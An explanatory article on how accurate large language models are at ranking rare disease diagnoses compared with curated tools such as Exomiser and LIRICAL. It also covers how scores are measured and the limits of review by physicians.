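# Large language models in rare disease diagnosis: their accuracy and the limits of physician review

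## Rare diseases, ranked diagnoses and review by a physician

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and answers in text. Since 2023, researchers have tried using these models to diagnose rare diseases. They describe a patient, and the model lists diseases that could explain the findings, with the most likely first. Physicians call this list a differential diagnosis. Usually, a model's list may be used only if a physician checks it before it affects anyone's care. People disagree about how good the lists are and how much the physician's check helps.

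### How rare, how many, how long

In Europe, a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. The threshold is 200,000 patients nationwide in the United States and 1 in 2,500 people in Japan. Ultra-rare diseases, which cause most of the difficulty for language models, affect fewer than 1 in a million people.

There is no agreed count of rare diseases. Orphanet, a reference database maintained by the French research institute Inserm, listed 6,527 in July 2025, of which 72.2% are genetic (Lucano, 2026, *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*). The Rare Diseases Clinical Research Network's *What are Rare Diseases?* gives a count of more than 10,000. Part of the difference is probably due to how each catalogue defines a single disease. Orphanet defines diseases by their clinical features, while OMIM, a catalogue of genes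 and the conditions linked to them, often has several entries for one clinical disease. Since 2020, Orphanet has added about 123 diseases a year and retired about 44.

Together these diseases affect an estimated 329 to 624 million people, very roughly one person in twenty. Most of those people have one of a small number of diseases. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, found that 84.5% of the diseases they analysed affect fewer than 1 person in a million, while 149 diseases account for nearly four fifths of all patients. Patients are even more concentrated in *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, where the 404 most common diseases cover 98% of patients and the 3,135 rarest cover less than 1%. A model that knew only the more common rare diseases could therefore work for most patients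 and still fail on most diseases, so any single accuracy figure depends heavily on whether the test samples patients or diseases.

The wait for a diagnosis also varies widely. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in Europe and found a mean of 4.7 years from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis. The median was only about nine months, but a quarter of patients waited five years or more, which raised the mean. Patients saw a professional within about five months on average, so most of the delay, 4.3 years, came after they had entered the health system. Of the respondents, 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, which in this survey included having symptoms dismissed or attributed to psychological causes. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, an Italian analysis of 7,909 patients, found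 a shorter mean of 3.4 years, with 46% waiting more than a year.

Both figures leave out patients who are never diagnosed, because time to diagnosis can only be measured in patients who have been diagnosed. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), roughly half of rare disease patients never get a diagnosis, even after extensive testing and specialist review.

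### The usual route to a diagnosis

The route to a rare disease diagnosis begins with a history, an examination and ordinary tests. If these don't explain the symptoms and the pattern looks genetic, the patient goes to a specialist. *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis* reports that doctors could enrol patients in the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project, a national sequencing programme, only after standard investigations had failed to produce a genetic diagnosis.

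The specialist then records the patient's phenotype, which is the set of observable features (signs, symptoms, abnormal scans and laboratory values). Software can use these features only if they are recorded in a standard vocabulary. The one in general use is the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which *Leaving no patient behind!* describes as a hierarchy of more than 15,500 terms. "Short stature", for instance, sits beneath a broader term for abnormal body height, so a program can detect that two differently worded records are similar. In routine care, however, hardly anyone enters HPO terms. *Pheno+* (2026) reports that the information is normally in free-text notes by many authors, scattered through the health record, and that someone must extract the terms by hand.

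The next step is to sequence either the exome (the small part of the DNA that codes for proteins) or the whole genome. The hard part is now finding the variants responsible for the disease. A person carries about 4 to 5 million variants, according to *Towards a standard benchmark for phenotype-driven variant and gene prioritisation algorithms*, and most have nothing to do with the disease. Software filters them by how common each variant is in the population, whether it is likely to damage a protein, whether it fits the inheritance pattern in the family, and whether the gene's known effects match the patient's phenotype. A geneticist assesses the remaining variants using the ACMG/AMP framework, a set of published criteria for classifying variants on a scale from benign to pathogenic. A certified laboratory confirms the finding, and the clinical team tells the family. Some clinics, such as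 the skeletal genetics clinic in *Integrating deep phenotyping with genetic analysis*, add a joint consultation across specialties and regular follow-up.

Most patients who go through all this still don't get a diagnosis. Genome sequencing finds one for 30–35% of patients in research cohorts with a high suspicion of rare disease and for 20–25% in routine practice, according to *From Single Cells to Diagnosis* (2026). National programmes have similar rates. *Short-read genome sequencing at population scale* (2026) cites 25% for the British pilot and 30.6% for 12,737 French patients. A negative result may not be final, because researchers keep linking new genes to diseases and reanalysing an old genome can lead to a diagnosis.

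### Where a language model comes in

Models can be used at several stages of diagnosis. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a hospital's health records for patients who may need sequencing and have not had it. Late in the process, Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI ran a model on 376 cases that specialists had already analysed without finding a diagnosis. Most of the disputed accuracy figures concern the step in between, where a model is given the patient's features and asked to name the disease.

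The model may receive a clinic letter or other free text, a list of HPO terms, or a paragraph that a program has assembled from such terms. In a benchmark that found large language models less accurate at diagnosis than older software, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) generated prompts that gave the patient's sex, age and age at onset, then the features present and those a doctor had looked for and ruled out. Some systems also take genetic data, either as a raw file of variants or as a table that someone has already filtered.

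Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, pooled 15 studies and found no significant difference between text and HPO terms as input. Adding genetic data, however, helps a great deal. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, tested their system DeepRare on 168 patients from a Shanghai hospital. It ranked the correct disease first in 39.9% of cases from HPO terms alone and in 69.1% when it also had the exome. For 162 patients from a hospital in Hunan, the figure rose from 33.3% to 63.6%.

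DeepRare is an agentic system, meaning that its language model works in several steps and uses search engines, databases and other tools before it answers. It first turns free text into HPO terms. It then looks for relevant literature and similar past cases, runs existing diagnostic software, and drafts a list of diseases. Next, it searches for each disease on the list and tests the candidates against what it finds. If it rules out every candidate, it goes back to collect more evidence. The physician receives a ranked list of up to five diseases, each with the reasoning behind it and links to sources.

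The instructions printed in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) require the system to return a ranked list of diagnoses, a plan for which tests to order and, where relevant, up to three non-genetic or mixed explanations. The system must also state that its output is not a diagnosis and that making one requires a genetics professional and a validated laboratory test.

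### How a ranked list is scored

The standard measure is top-k accuracy, also called recall@k or Hit@k. It is the share of test cases in which the correct disease is among the first k diagnoses listed. Top-1 accuracy counts only cases in which the correct disease is ranked first, while top-5 and top-10 accuracy count those in which it is anywhere in the first five or ten.

Take an invented patient, a seven-year-old girl with delayed speech, short stature, a small head and a history of feeding problems. She has CTCF-related disorder, a genetic condition of development. The model returns ten names. Cornelia de Lange syndrome is first, KBG syndrome second, Kabuki syndrome third, and CTCF-related disorder fourth. (The mix-up is realistic. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare frequently confuses this disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome.) By top-1 accuracy the model has failed on her case.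 By top-5 and top-10 accuracy it has succeeded, and just as fully as if it had put her disease first. Add three more invented patients and the same model earns three very different scores:

| Patient | Rank of the correct disease | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The girl | 4 | miss | hit | hit |
| Second patient | 1 | hit | hit | hit |
| Third patient | 8 | miss | miss | hit |
| Fourth patient | not on the list | miss | miss | miss |
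| **Accuracy** | | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** |

OpenAI's o1-preview from 2024, the best language model that Reese and colleagues tested, ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of 5,213 published cases, in the top three in 31.2% and in the top ten in 36.8%. In the other 63.2%, a physician could have read all ten names without finding the correct disease. A longer list also gives the physician more diseases to consider and perhaps to test for, a burden that top-k accuracy doesn't measure.

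Researchers must also decide what counts as a match. Reese and colleagues accepted "geleophysic dysplasia" when the record had "geleophysic dysplasia 2", because the test included no genetic information to distinguish the subtypes. They used software rather than human judges to compare diagnoses through a standard catalogue of diseases, because two scorers in an earlier study of 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* had agreed on only 66% of the scores. Zhao and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge matches. Top-1 figures from different papers may therefore be based on different definitions of a correct answer, as well as different kinds of patients.

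### Four outcomes of review

Physician review, or "human in the loop", means that a physician must accept, change or reject the model's suggestion before it affects care. Accepting or rejecting a single suggestion has four possible outcomes. If the suggestion is right, accepting it gives the patient a correct diagnosis and rejecting it discards one. If the suggestion is wrong, accepting it passes the error on to the patient, while rejecting it stops the error but does not by itself produce the right answer. For example, a physician who rules out Cornelia de Lange syndrome in the invented girl still has three other suggested diagnoses to consider, or a gene test to order.

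The number of wrong diagnoses that pass review depends on both the model and the physician. Nguyen and colleagues found a pooled top-1 accuracy of 43.3%, so out of 100 first suggestions, about 43 would be right and 57 wrong. If, for illustration, physicians accepted nine in ten of the right suggestions and one in five of the wrong ones, they would accept about 39 right diagnoses and 11 wrong ones. More than a fifth of the diagnoses they accepted would be wrong, even though they rejected four out of five errors.

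Automation bias and calibration can both affect those rates. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model labels a set of suggestions 80% certain, about 80% of them are correct. In the Boston project, the model's confidence scores averaged 85.6 on cases it consistently got right and 42.1 on those it got wrong or could not name. The scores helped reviewers decide where to look first, but OpenAI warns that they were not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85.6 does not mean an 85.6% chance of being right.

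Review can also involve very different amounts of work. In Boston, at least two team members examined each candidate under the ACMG/AMP criteria, and a finding counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory had confirmed it and the clinical team had reported it to the family. A general physician who reads a ranked list between two appointments is also a human in the loop. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) notes that most clinicians see only a few rare disease cases in a career, so that physician may have little experience with which to judge the list.

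### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether the models are accurate enough to use on rare diseases. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare had an average top-1 accuracy of 57.18% from HPO terms alone, compared with 33.39% for the next best method they tried, and they present it as a tool for physicians now. Reese and colleagues found that every language model in their test did worse than Exomiser, an established program that ranks diseases by comparing HPO terms with an expert-maintained database. The pooled evidence does not settle the question, because Nguyen and colleagues judged all 19 results in their analysis to be at high risk of bias, and none of the studies had followed new patients forward in time. Eleven of the 19 results also came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024 that newer ones have since overtaken.

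The other dispute is about whether physician review makes the models' errors tolerable, and agreement on the accuracy figures would not settle it. One view is that a wrong suggestion does little harm as long as experts and a laboratory check it before it affects the patient, so even a model that is often wrong can be useful if it finds leads that nobody else had time to find. The opposing worry is that physician review is least reliable in the same cases where the model is. In *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, Spichak (2026) reports research in which experts deferred to an AI that was wrong. She also quotes the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, who suspects that such errors are even harder to detect in rare diseases, where the evidence is poorer and physicians have less to learn from.

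## The case for using language models on rare diseases now

The first argument for using language models now is that any one physician can know only a little about rare diseases. Most doctors have never seen most of these diseases, so they are unlikely to think of them when making a diagnosis. Specialists have the same problem on a smaller scale. TechInformed quotes Alan Beggs, who directs the Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research in Boston, as saying that researchers like him "can't possibly keep 8,000 different diseases in our heads". Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *RareLens* that the people with this expertise work in specialised centres that many patients worldwide cannot reach.

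On this view, a model should be compared with the care that patients get without it, which for many means years of waiting. If a patient's doctors have no candidate disease, a list of five may help even if it is wrong more often than right, provided that someone can check it at a reasonable cost. Producing the list takes little time or money. RareLens, a system that pools the answers of several models, took about 11 minutes to take a patient's case from screening to prognosis, and its calls to outside models cost about 46 US cents. The argument depends on whether the models name diseases that physicians miss.

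### Models against physicians

In *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models from the GPT-4 generation on 152 cases from a Chinese case repository, covering 66 rare diseases. They used only records from before the first confirmed diagnosis and removed genetic results, biopsies and other findings that would have revealed the diagnosis. Each model listed five diseases, and a case counted as correct if the list included the right one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78.9%, Gemini Advanced 67.8%, GPT-4o 63.2% and Llama 3.1 405B 57.2%, compared with 26.3% for physicians.

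That last figure comes from one physician. Ao and colleagues recruited three chief physicians from a nephrology department, each with more than 15 years of experience, but two withdrew because the cases were so complex. The third worked through all 152, which included diseases far outside nephrology, such as phenylketonuria, autoimmune encephalitis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, and could not think of five diagnoses for some of them. The published confidence interval, 20.0% to 33.6%, accounts for chance in the choice of cases but not for differences between physicians. A neurologist or a mixed panel might have scored much higher. The result is therefore weak evidence about models and physicians in general. It is closer to a measure of how one experienced specialist performs outside their own field, and many rare disease patients have been seen by a specialist in that position.

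DeepRare, the agentic system from Zhao and colleagues, was tested against stronger physicians. According to ICT&Health's *DeepRare AI outperforms physicians in rare disease diagnosis*, five physicians, each with more than ten years of experience, received the same information as the system on 163 complex cases. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of cases and the physicians in 54.6%, a gap of about 16 cases. These physicians scored about twice as high as the nephrologist, even though they were judged by the stricter top-1 measure. The cases were different, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but they show how much a model's apparent lead can depend on which physicians researchers recruit.

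More direct evidence that models find what physicians miss comes from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for patients whose ordinary investigations have failed. VUMC News' *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025) reports that two language models reached the diagnosis in 13.3% and 10.0% of the network's cases, against a historical rate of 5.6% for clinical review. The sample was only 90 cases, so 13.3% is 12 patients. But other physicians had already failed to diagnose these patients. The same was true of the 376 unsolved cases in Boston, where a model's suggestions led to 18 diagnoses.

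The pattern may extend beyond rare diseases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which Microsoft's tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases of all kinds.

### What tools and procedures add to a model

Given only a list of HPO terms, a language model does much worse on its own than inside DeepRare. Zhao and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that GPT-4o alone ranked the correct disease first in 25.6% of cases, averaged over five public datasets, compared with 54.7% inside DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, improved from 26.2% to 56.9%. Changing the central model made little difference to the system's accuracy, which suggests that most of the gain comes from how DeepRare organises the work.

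A central language model assigns searches to specialised agents. They use more than 40 tools and sources, including PubMed and clinical guidelines, and add what they find to a shared memory bank. The central model proposes diseases from this evidence and checks each one before ranking them.

In the version *Nature* published in February 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare on nine datasets covering 2,919 diseases. Its top-1 accuracy from HPO terms averaged 57.2% but varied considerably by specialty. In the preprint, DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first in 66% of kidney and urinary cases but only 31% of lung cases. It did better on diseases that involved several specialties, probably because those patients have more distinctive combinations of findings.

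Among the 168 Shanghai patients with exome data, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 69.1% and Exomiser in 55.9%, a difference of about 22 patients. DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, so the result shows that a language model and a curated tool together can find more than the tool alone. It does not show that a language model can beat Exomiser without curated tools, but for a clinic that already runs Exomiser, the benefit of combining them is arguably the more useful finding.

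Zhao and colleagues also report in their preprint that experts agreed with DeepRare's reasoning 95.4% of the time. This figure is the average share of cited references that the experts accepted in each case, not the share of diagnoses that were correct. Ten associate chief physicians who specialise in rare diseases reviewed 180 of the system's outputs, with three physicians to a case. They marked a reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the system's final diagnosis. The references they rejected were either invented web addresses or sources unrelated to the true disease.

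A reference can be real and relevant even when the diagnosis it supports is wrong. This probably happened often. DeepRare's first choice was wrong in roughly four cases out of ten across the test sets, and reviewers' average approval rate for references could not have reached 95.4% if they had rejected the references in all of those cases. Good references make a suggestion quicker to check, but they are poor evidence that it is correct. The BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis*, an outside comment, calls DeepRare a conceptual advance whose clinical impact "remains to be proven".

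Models released in 2026 still benefit from this kind of support. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* describes liteOdyssey, in which a single model follows a written diagnostic procedure and consults public databases. The researchers developed the procedure on 50 cases over 42 rounds. In each round, a second model criticised the attempts and clinicians decided which corrections to keep. On LIRICAL, a public set of 370 cases, GPT-5.4 ranked the correct disease first in 35.1% of cases on its own and in 58.6% with the procedure and databases. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 57.6% with the same support.

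The researchers then measured how much each part contributed, using a stricter definition of a match. A better prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy only from 34.3% to 36.8%. Access to the databases brought it to 44.9%, and the full procedure to 55.9%. So the model needed both information it lacked and instructions on how to weigh it.

The gain was much smaller on harder patients. In 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, the procedure raised GPT-5.3's top-1 accuracy from 16.7% to 20.4%, even after the researchers had adapted it to that group. Physicians who scored a sample without knowing which system had produced each answer found the exact diagnosis in 31.8% of outputs with the procedure and 26.6% without it. All of these patients had been through a standard workup without a diagnosis, so supporters can fairly argue that a correct first answer for even one in five is a good result.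 Still, 20.4% is far below the 58.6% from the public cases.

### Recognising the disease sooner

A model is more useful at the first visit, because a doctor who does not suspect a rare disease will not order the tests that would find it. Identifying the right disease only after the decisive test has come back saves the patient little time.

RareLens addresses that visit. For diagnosis, its developers gave each case to eleven language models, and each model listed five diseases. Their lists differed widely and together contained an average of 26.7 different diseases per case. A ranking program trained on solved cases then merged the lists, based on which models had proposed each disease, how high they had ranked it and how confident they were. Chen and colleagues compared the merged list on 8,567 cases with the individual models, of which GPT-5 was the best.

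| System | First visit, top-1 | First visit, top-5 | After follow-up, top-1 | After follow-up, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 57.1% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 91.9% |
| RareLens | 65.5% | 79.6% | 88.4% | 96.1% |

For the first visit, the models received only the patient's demographic details, history and examination findings. The follow-up record added laboratory results, scans, and any biopsies and genetic tests. Some follow-up cases must have included a test result that all but established the diagnosis, so the first-visit scores are the better guide to what a model could contribute.

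Even those scores may overstate accuracy. The cases came from published case reports and a US hospital database, and someone who writes up a case already knows the diagnosis and can choose which findings to mention. GPT-5 may also have been trained on some of the reports.

The same researchers compared RareLens with 23 physicians from ten hospitals, using 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without. The first task was to flag patients who might have a rare disease. Working alone, physicians flagged 36.9% of the patients who had one, while RareLens flagged 78.4%. When physicians could see RareLens's output after forming their own impression, they flagged 56.9%. The second task was to list five candidate diseases at the first visit, including the correct one. Unaided physicians both flagged the patient and listed the correct disease for 7.0% of all patients with rare diseases, compared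 with 32.4% for assisted physicians and 52.3% for RareLens.

Perhaps the best support for using models now is how much RareLens helped physicians. Most of their unaided failures happened before they had considered a rare disease, and seeing the model's output corrected many of these. At the first-visit diagnosis, assistance turned 47.4% of the physicians' wrong answers into right ones and only 4.8% of their right answers into wrong ones. Physicians with RareLens still did worse than RareLens alone, so they must have passed over some of its correct suggestions.

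Screening every patient would also produce many false alarms. In a separate test of the screening step, 81.8% of the patients whom RareLens flagged had a rare disease, but 27% of all patients in that test had one. If only one in twenty did, which is closer to estimates for the general population, the same error rates would give about 39 correct flags and 62 false ones per 1,000 patients. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the patients who are wrongly flagged.

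Chen, Zhou and colleagues followed real patients from visit to visit in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026). They present RaDaR, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which makes it about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-R1, the large open model from which it learned. A hospital can run RaDaR on its own computers, so patient records don't have to leave the building.

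The team built RaDaR from a smaller model that already imitated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They assembled 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic cases, and had DeepSeek-R1 reason through each one to a diagnosis. When it got a case wrong, they showed it the answer and had it try again. They then trained RaDaR to reproduce the successful reasoning. In a second round of training, RaDaR made several attempts at the same case. The team paired attempts that reached the right diagnosis with attempts that didn't, and used 14,250 of these pairs to train RaDaR to favour the successful ones.

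To see whether RaDaR could have shortened the search for a diagnosis, the team took the records of 113 patients at two Beijing hospitals. All had eventually received a rare disease diagnosis that nobody had suspected at their first visit there. The team gave RaDaR everything on record for each patient up to the first visit, then up to the second, and so on, and it listed possible diseases at each visit. Reviewers compared the earliest visit at which the final diagnosis appeared on RaDaR's list with the visit at which a physician had first written down the disease or ordered a test specific to it.

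RaDaR listed the disease before the physicians did in 61% of patients, at the same visit in 26%, and later or not at all in 13%. One patient whose disease it listed earlier had a 16-year history of fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body, and exome sequencing of the blood had found nothing. RaDaR proposed PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit, while the physicians first considered it at the fourth. The mutation behind this condition may be confined to the affected tissue, so blood tests often miss it. A genetic test on a tissue sample later supported the diagnosis.

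The average lead was 1.6 visits, or 1.9 months. That is modest beside the average of 46 months between these patients' first symptoms and first suspicion. About 40 of those months passed before they reached either hospital. The developers suggest that RaDaR could save more time if doctors used it earlier and more widely. It might, but earlier records contain fewer investigations, and the team found that new imaging or procedure results made RaDaR more likely to correct a wrong answer.

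The 61% also depends on a lenient test. The paper describes lists of up to ten diseases per visit, although its methods section gives the top five as the main measure. Each visit could have produced several wrong candidates, and the study did not measure the burden of following them up. Every patient was known to have a rare disease, so the study could not measure false alarms in patients without one. The developers also ran a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed more cases with RaDaR than with internet search alone, but the physicians worked on written cases rather than with their own patients.

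### Whether a lead holds in another hospital

The main objection to acting on these results comes from RaDaR's developers. They tested their model on the admission records of 334 patients at four hospitals, cutting each record off before the first mention of the diagnosis. They also ran DeepRare at three of the hospitals. The table shows top-5 accuracy, with DeepRare's scores calculated from the gaps that Chen and colleagues report.

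| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital, Beijing | 211 | 66.9% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu Hospital, Beijing | 35 | 72.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing Hospital, Xi'an | 27 | 84.1% | 63.0% |
| KK Women's and Children's Hospital, Singapore | 61 | 48.1% | not compared |

DeepRare had outscored experienced physicians and 15 other diagnostic systems in its developers' tests, but it finished 21 to 35 points behind in this comparison. At the largest hospital, its top five diagnoses left out the correct disease for two out of three patients.

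Part of the 35-point gap may have arisen because the RaDaR team could not reproduce DeepRare completely. One of DeepRare's tools was offline in May 2026, and its developers had released only part of the collection of solved cases that it searches. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* reports that DeepRare scored 39.5% on the LIRICAL cases without this collection and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it. A loss of 12 to 17 points would not explain the whole gap, and DeepRare had some of the solved cases to search in the hospital test. The comparison also has a common weakness, which is that RaDaR's developers ran it themselves.

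The team attributes DeepRare's weakness to the information it loses when it converts a clinical record into HPO terms. Some terms come out wrong, and details with no matching term are left out. RaDaR normally reads the record as written, and its accuracy also fell sharply when it received only the terms. If this explanation is right, DeepRare's weakness is a reason to choose a different kind of language model for hospital notes, but the wider case for using language models still holds.

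Other rankings change with the test too. On RareBench, a public collection of cases described in HPO terms, a general open model from OpenAI beat RaDaR by about one point on top-5 accuracy, and the curated tool LIRICAL (which shares its name with the set of cases) had the best top-1 score. Curated tools can also lead because of the choice of test. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, examined Phenomizer, which compares a patient's HPO terms with known disease profiles. Many of their test cases came from the same publications that curators had used to write those profiles. When the researchers removed the profile entries based only on a test case's own publication, Phenomizer's top-1 accuracy fell from 44.8% to 12.2%.

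Accuracy depends as much on the hospital as on the system. RaDaR scored 36 points higher in Xi'an than in Singapore, a gap about as large as its largest lead over DeepRare. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, it led two much larger general models by only about five points. A hospital that picks a system from a published ranking could easily pick the wrong one for its patients.

The practical step for a hospital that wants to use the models now is to test them on rare disease patients it has already diagnosed. It can cut off each patient's record before the point when anyone suspected the disease, then count how often each system lists the right diagnosis. RaDaR's weights are public, so a hospital with suitable computers could test it without sending records to an outside company. A hospital that has diagnosed only a few dozen such patients would get a rough estimate at best, and would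 learn hardly anything about how the systems perform on diseases it has never seen.

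## The case for keeping curated diagnostic tools in the lead

Some researchers would leave the ranking of rare diseases to software that hospitals already have. These curated diagnostic tools, such as Exomiser and LIRICAL, compare a patient's HPO terms with disease profiles that experts write and keep up to date, then score every disease in their database. The HPO project's collection had profiles for 8,297 diseases in July 2024, according to *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*. A language model ranks only the diseases that come up as it writes its answer, and nobody can predict which ones it will leave out.

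Curated tools also give each disease its number in a standard catalogue, so laboratories and other programs can identify the condition unambiguously. Language models are less reliable with identifiers. In *Consistent Performance of GPT-4o in Rare Disease Diagnosis Across Nine Languages*, the researchers asked GPT-4o for disease names alone because models can invent plausible catalogue numbers. In *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 started from a real gene, OPA1, and continued the series to OPA50, which does not exist.

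A physician can check how a curated tool reached its ranking, and the tool produces the same list each time it is given the same terms and the same version of the database. Kim and colleagues asked their models each question three times. Of the questions that a GPT model answered correctly at least once, it did not answer 27.5% correctly all three times.

These advantages would matter less if curated tools were less accurate than language models. The main evidence that they are more accurate is a February 2026 comparison by Reese and colleagues, in which Exomiser beat seven language models on 5,213 cases.

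### How the tools rank diseases

A feature that occurs in few diseases is a better clue than one that occurs in many. Curated tools measure the difference with a term's information content, for which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RareBench*, give the formula:

IC(t) = −ln(number of diseases with term t ÷ number of all diseases)

A disease counts as having a term if its profile includes that term or a more specific one beneath it in the HPO hierarchy. In a database of 8,000 diseases, a term found in 10 of them scores −ln(10/8,000), or 6.7, while a term found in 2,000 scores 1.4. A disease that shares only the rarer term with the patient therefore scores almost five times as high as one that shares only the more common term.

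A patient's terms often don't exactly match a disease's profile. If the patient has no thumb and the profile lists a short thumb, the tool can look for the most specific term that covers both, such as an underdeveloped or missing thumb. If 200 of the 8,000 diseases have that broader feature, it scores 3.7, and the disease gets partial credit. A typical tool finds the best match for each of the patient's terms and averages the scores. It may then repeat the comparison starting from the disease's features, so that a disease scores lower if it has many features the patient lacks.

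This method works well for patients with unusual features and badly for patients with common ones. The invented girl with CTCF-related disorder has features, such as short stature and delayed speech, that each occur in many genetic diseases, so they would do little to distinguish between candidates.

Exomiser uses data from animals as well as humans, so it can propose a gene that nobody has yet linked to a human disease. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* describes how it gives each gene a phenotype score from 0 to 1. The score reflects the best match between the patient's features and those of a human disease linked to the gene, or of mice or zebrafish in which researchers have studied the same gene. Exomiser also checks genes that interact with that gene. If the patient's variants don't fit how the disease is inherited, Exomiser can halve the score.

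When the patient's DNA sequence is available, Exomiser combines the phenotype score with a score for each variant, based on how rare it is and how likely it is to do damage. *Computational evaluation of exome sequence data using human and model organism phenotypes* gives the rarity score as 1 − 0.13533 × e^(100f), where f is the variant's frequency in the population, with negative values set to zero. A variant absent from the reference population scores 0.86, one with a frequency of 1% scores 0.63, and anything at 2% or above scores zero.

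LIRICAL uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how often a feature occurs in patients with a disease and in everyone else:

LR = P(feature | disease) ÷ P(feature | no disease)

A feature found in 80% of patients with a disease and 2% of other people has a likelihood ratio of 40, while one found in 60% and 30% has a ratio of only 2. *Curation and expansion of the Human Phenotype Ontology for systemic autoinflammatory diseases* explains that LIRICAL takes both frequencies from the HPO database. LIRICAL then combines the ratios for all the patient's features into a probability for each disease.

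A rare diagnosis needs a lot of evidence. Suppose that 8,000 diseases start out equally likely, and a patient has three independent features whose likelihood ratios for one disease are 40, 20 and 10. The ratios multiply to 8,000, which raises the probability of that disease from 1 in 8,000 to about 50%. Without the feature whose ratio is 40, the probability would be about 2.4%.

*Phenotype-aware prioritisation of rare Mendelian disease variants* notes that LIRICAL reports the likelihood ratio for each feature along with the final probability. A physician can therefore see which finding put a disease at the top and question it. In a case from *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities*, clinicians gave LIRICAL an exome and seven terms, including low muscle tone, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart, and feeding difficulties.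 It ranked the gene ARID1B first, with a probability of 96%. This result and other tests helped the team reclassify the patient's ARID1B variant as likely pathogenic. However, the accuracy of the probability depends on the frequencies used to calculate it, which are rough guesses for a disease with only a handful of known patients.

### Exomiser against seven language models

Reese and colleagues reviewed 36 earlier tests of language models on diagnosis, which had a median of 78 cases each. In 34 of them, people judged whether the answers were right. Reese and colleagues instead used software to mark the answers in their own test, which had 5,213 cases from 726 publications and covered 378 genetic diseases. Experts had converted each patient's findings into HPO terms, 16 per case on average, and a clinician had checked the result.

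Exomiser received the terms directly, while the language models received them in a short generated description. Neither was given genetic data. The scoring software matched 94% of the language models' answers to entries in Mondo, a catalogue of diseases. It ignored differences between genetic subtypes for both Exomiser and the language models.

| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
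| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (best general model) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (best medical model) | 19% | 28% | 31% |

Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in about 620 more cases than o1-preview did. The other general models, GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all outperformed the three models built for medicine. One of those three, MedFound-176B, had the correct disease in its top ten in only 0.25% of cases, although its developers have described a version trained for diagnosis that was not available for testing. Exomiser also led in separate analyses of patients with heart, immune or neurological features, and of patients with few or many recorded terms.

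The gap between Exomiser and o1-preview is wider for top-10 accuracy (22 points) than for top-1 (12 points), perhaps partly because of list length. Exomiser can rank its whole database, whereas GPT-4o averaged about five candidate diseases per list in the test across nine languages (just over 210,000 candidates in 44,198 lists). If o1-preview's lists were similarly short, it never offered ten names in many of its top-10 failures. List length doesn't affect the top-1 comparison in this way.

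Several of the paper's authors develop Exomiser, and Mondo comes from the same research consortium, the Monarch Initiative. That is a reason for caution, but the authors marked the answers by a published rule and released the cases, prompts and responses, so others can repeat the test.

A more serious worry is that some of the test cases may have been used to build Exomiser's disease profiles, since both draw on published patients. The same kind of overlap inflated Phenomizer's score in the test by Jiang and colleagues. The language models may also have been trained on some of these publications, and nobody knows whether they or Exomiser benefited more.

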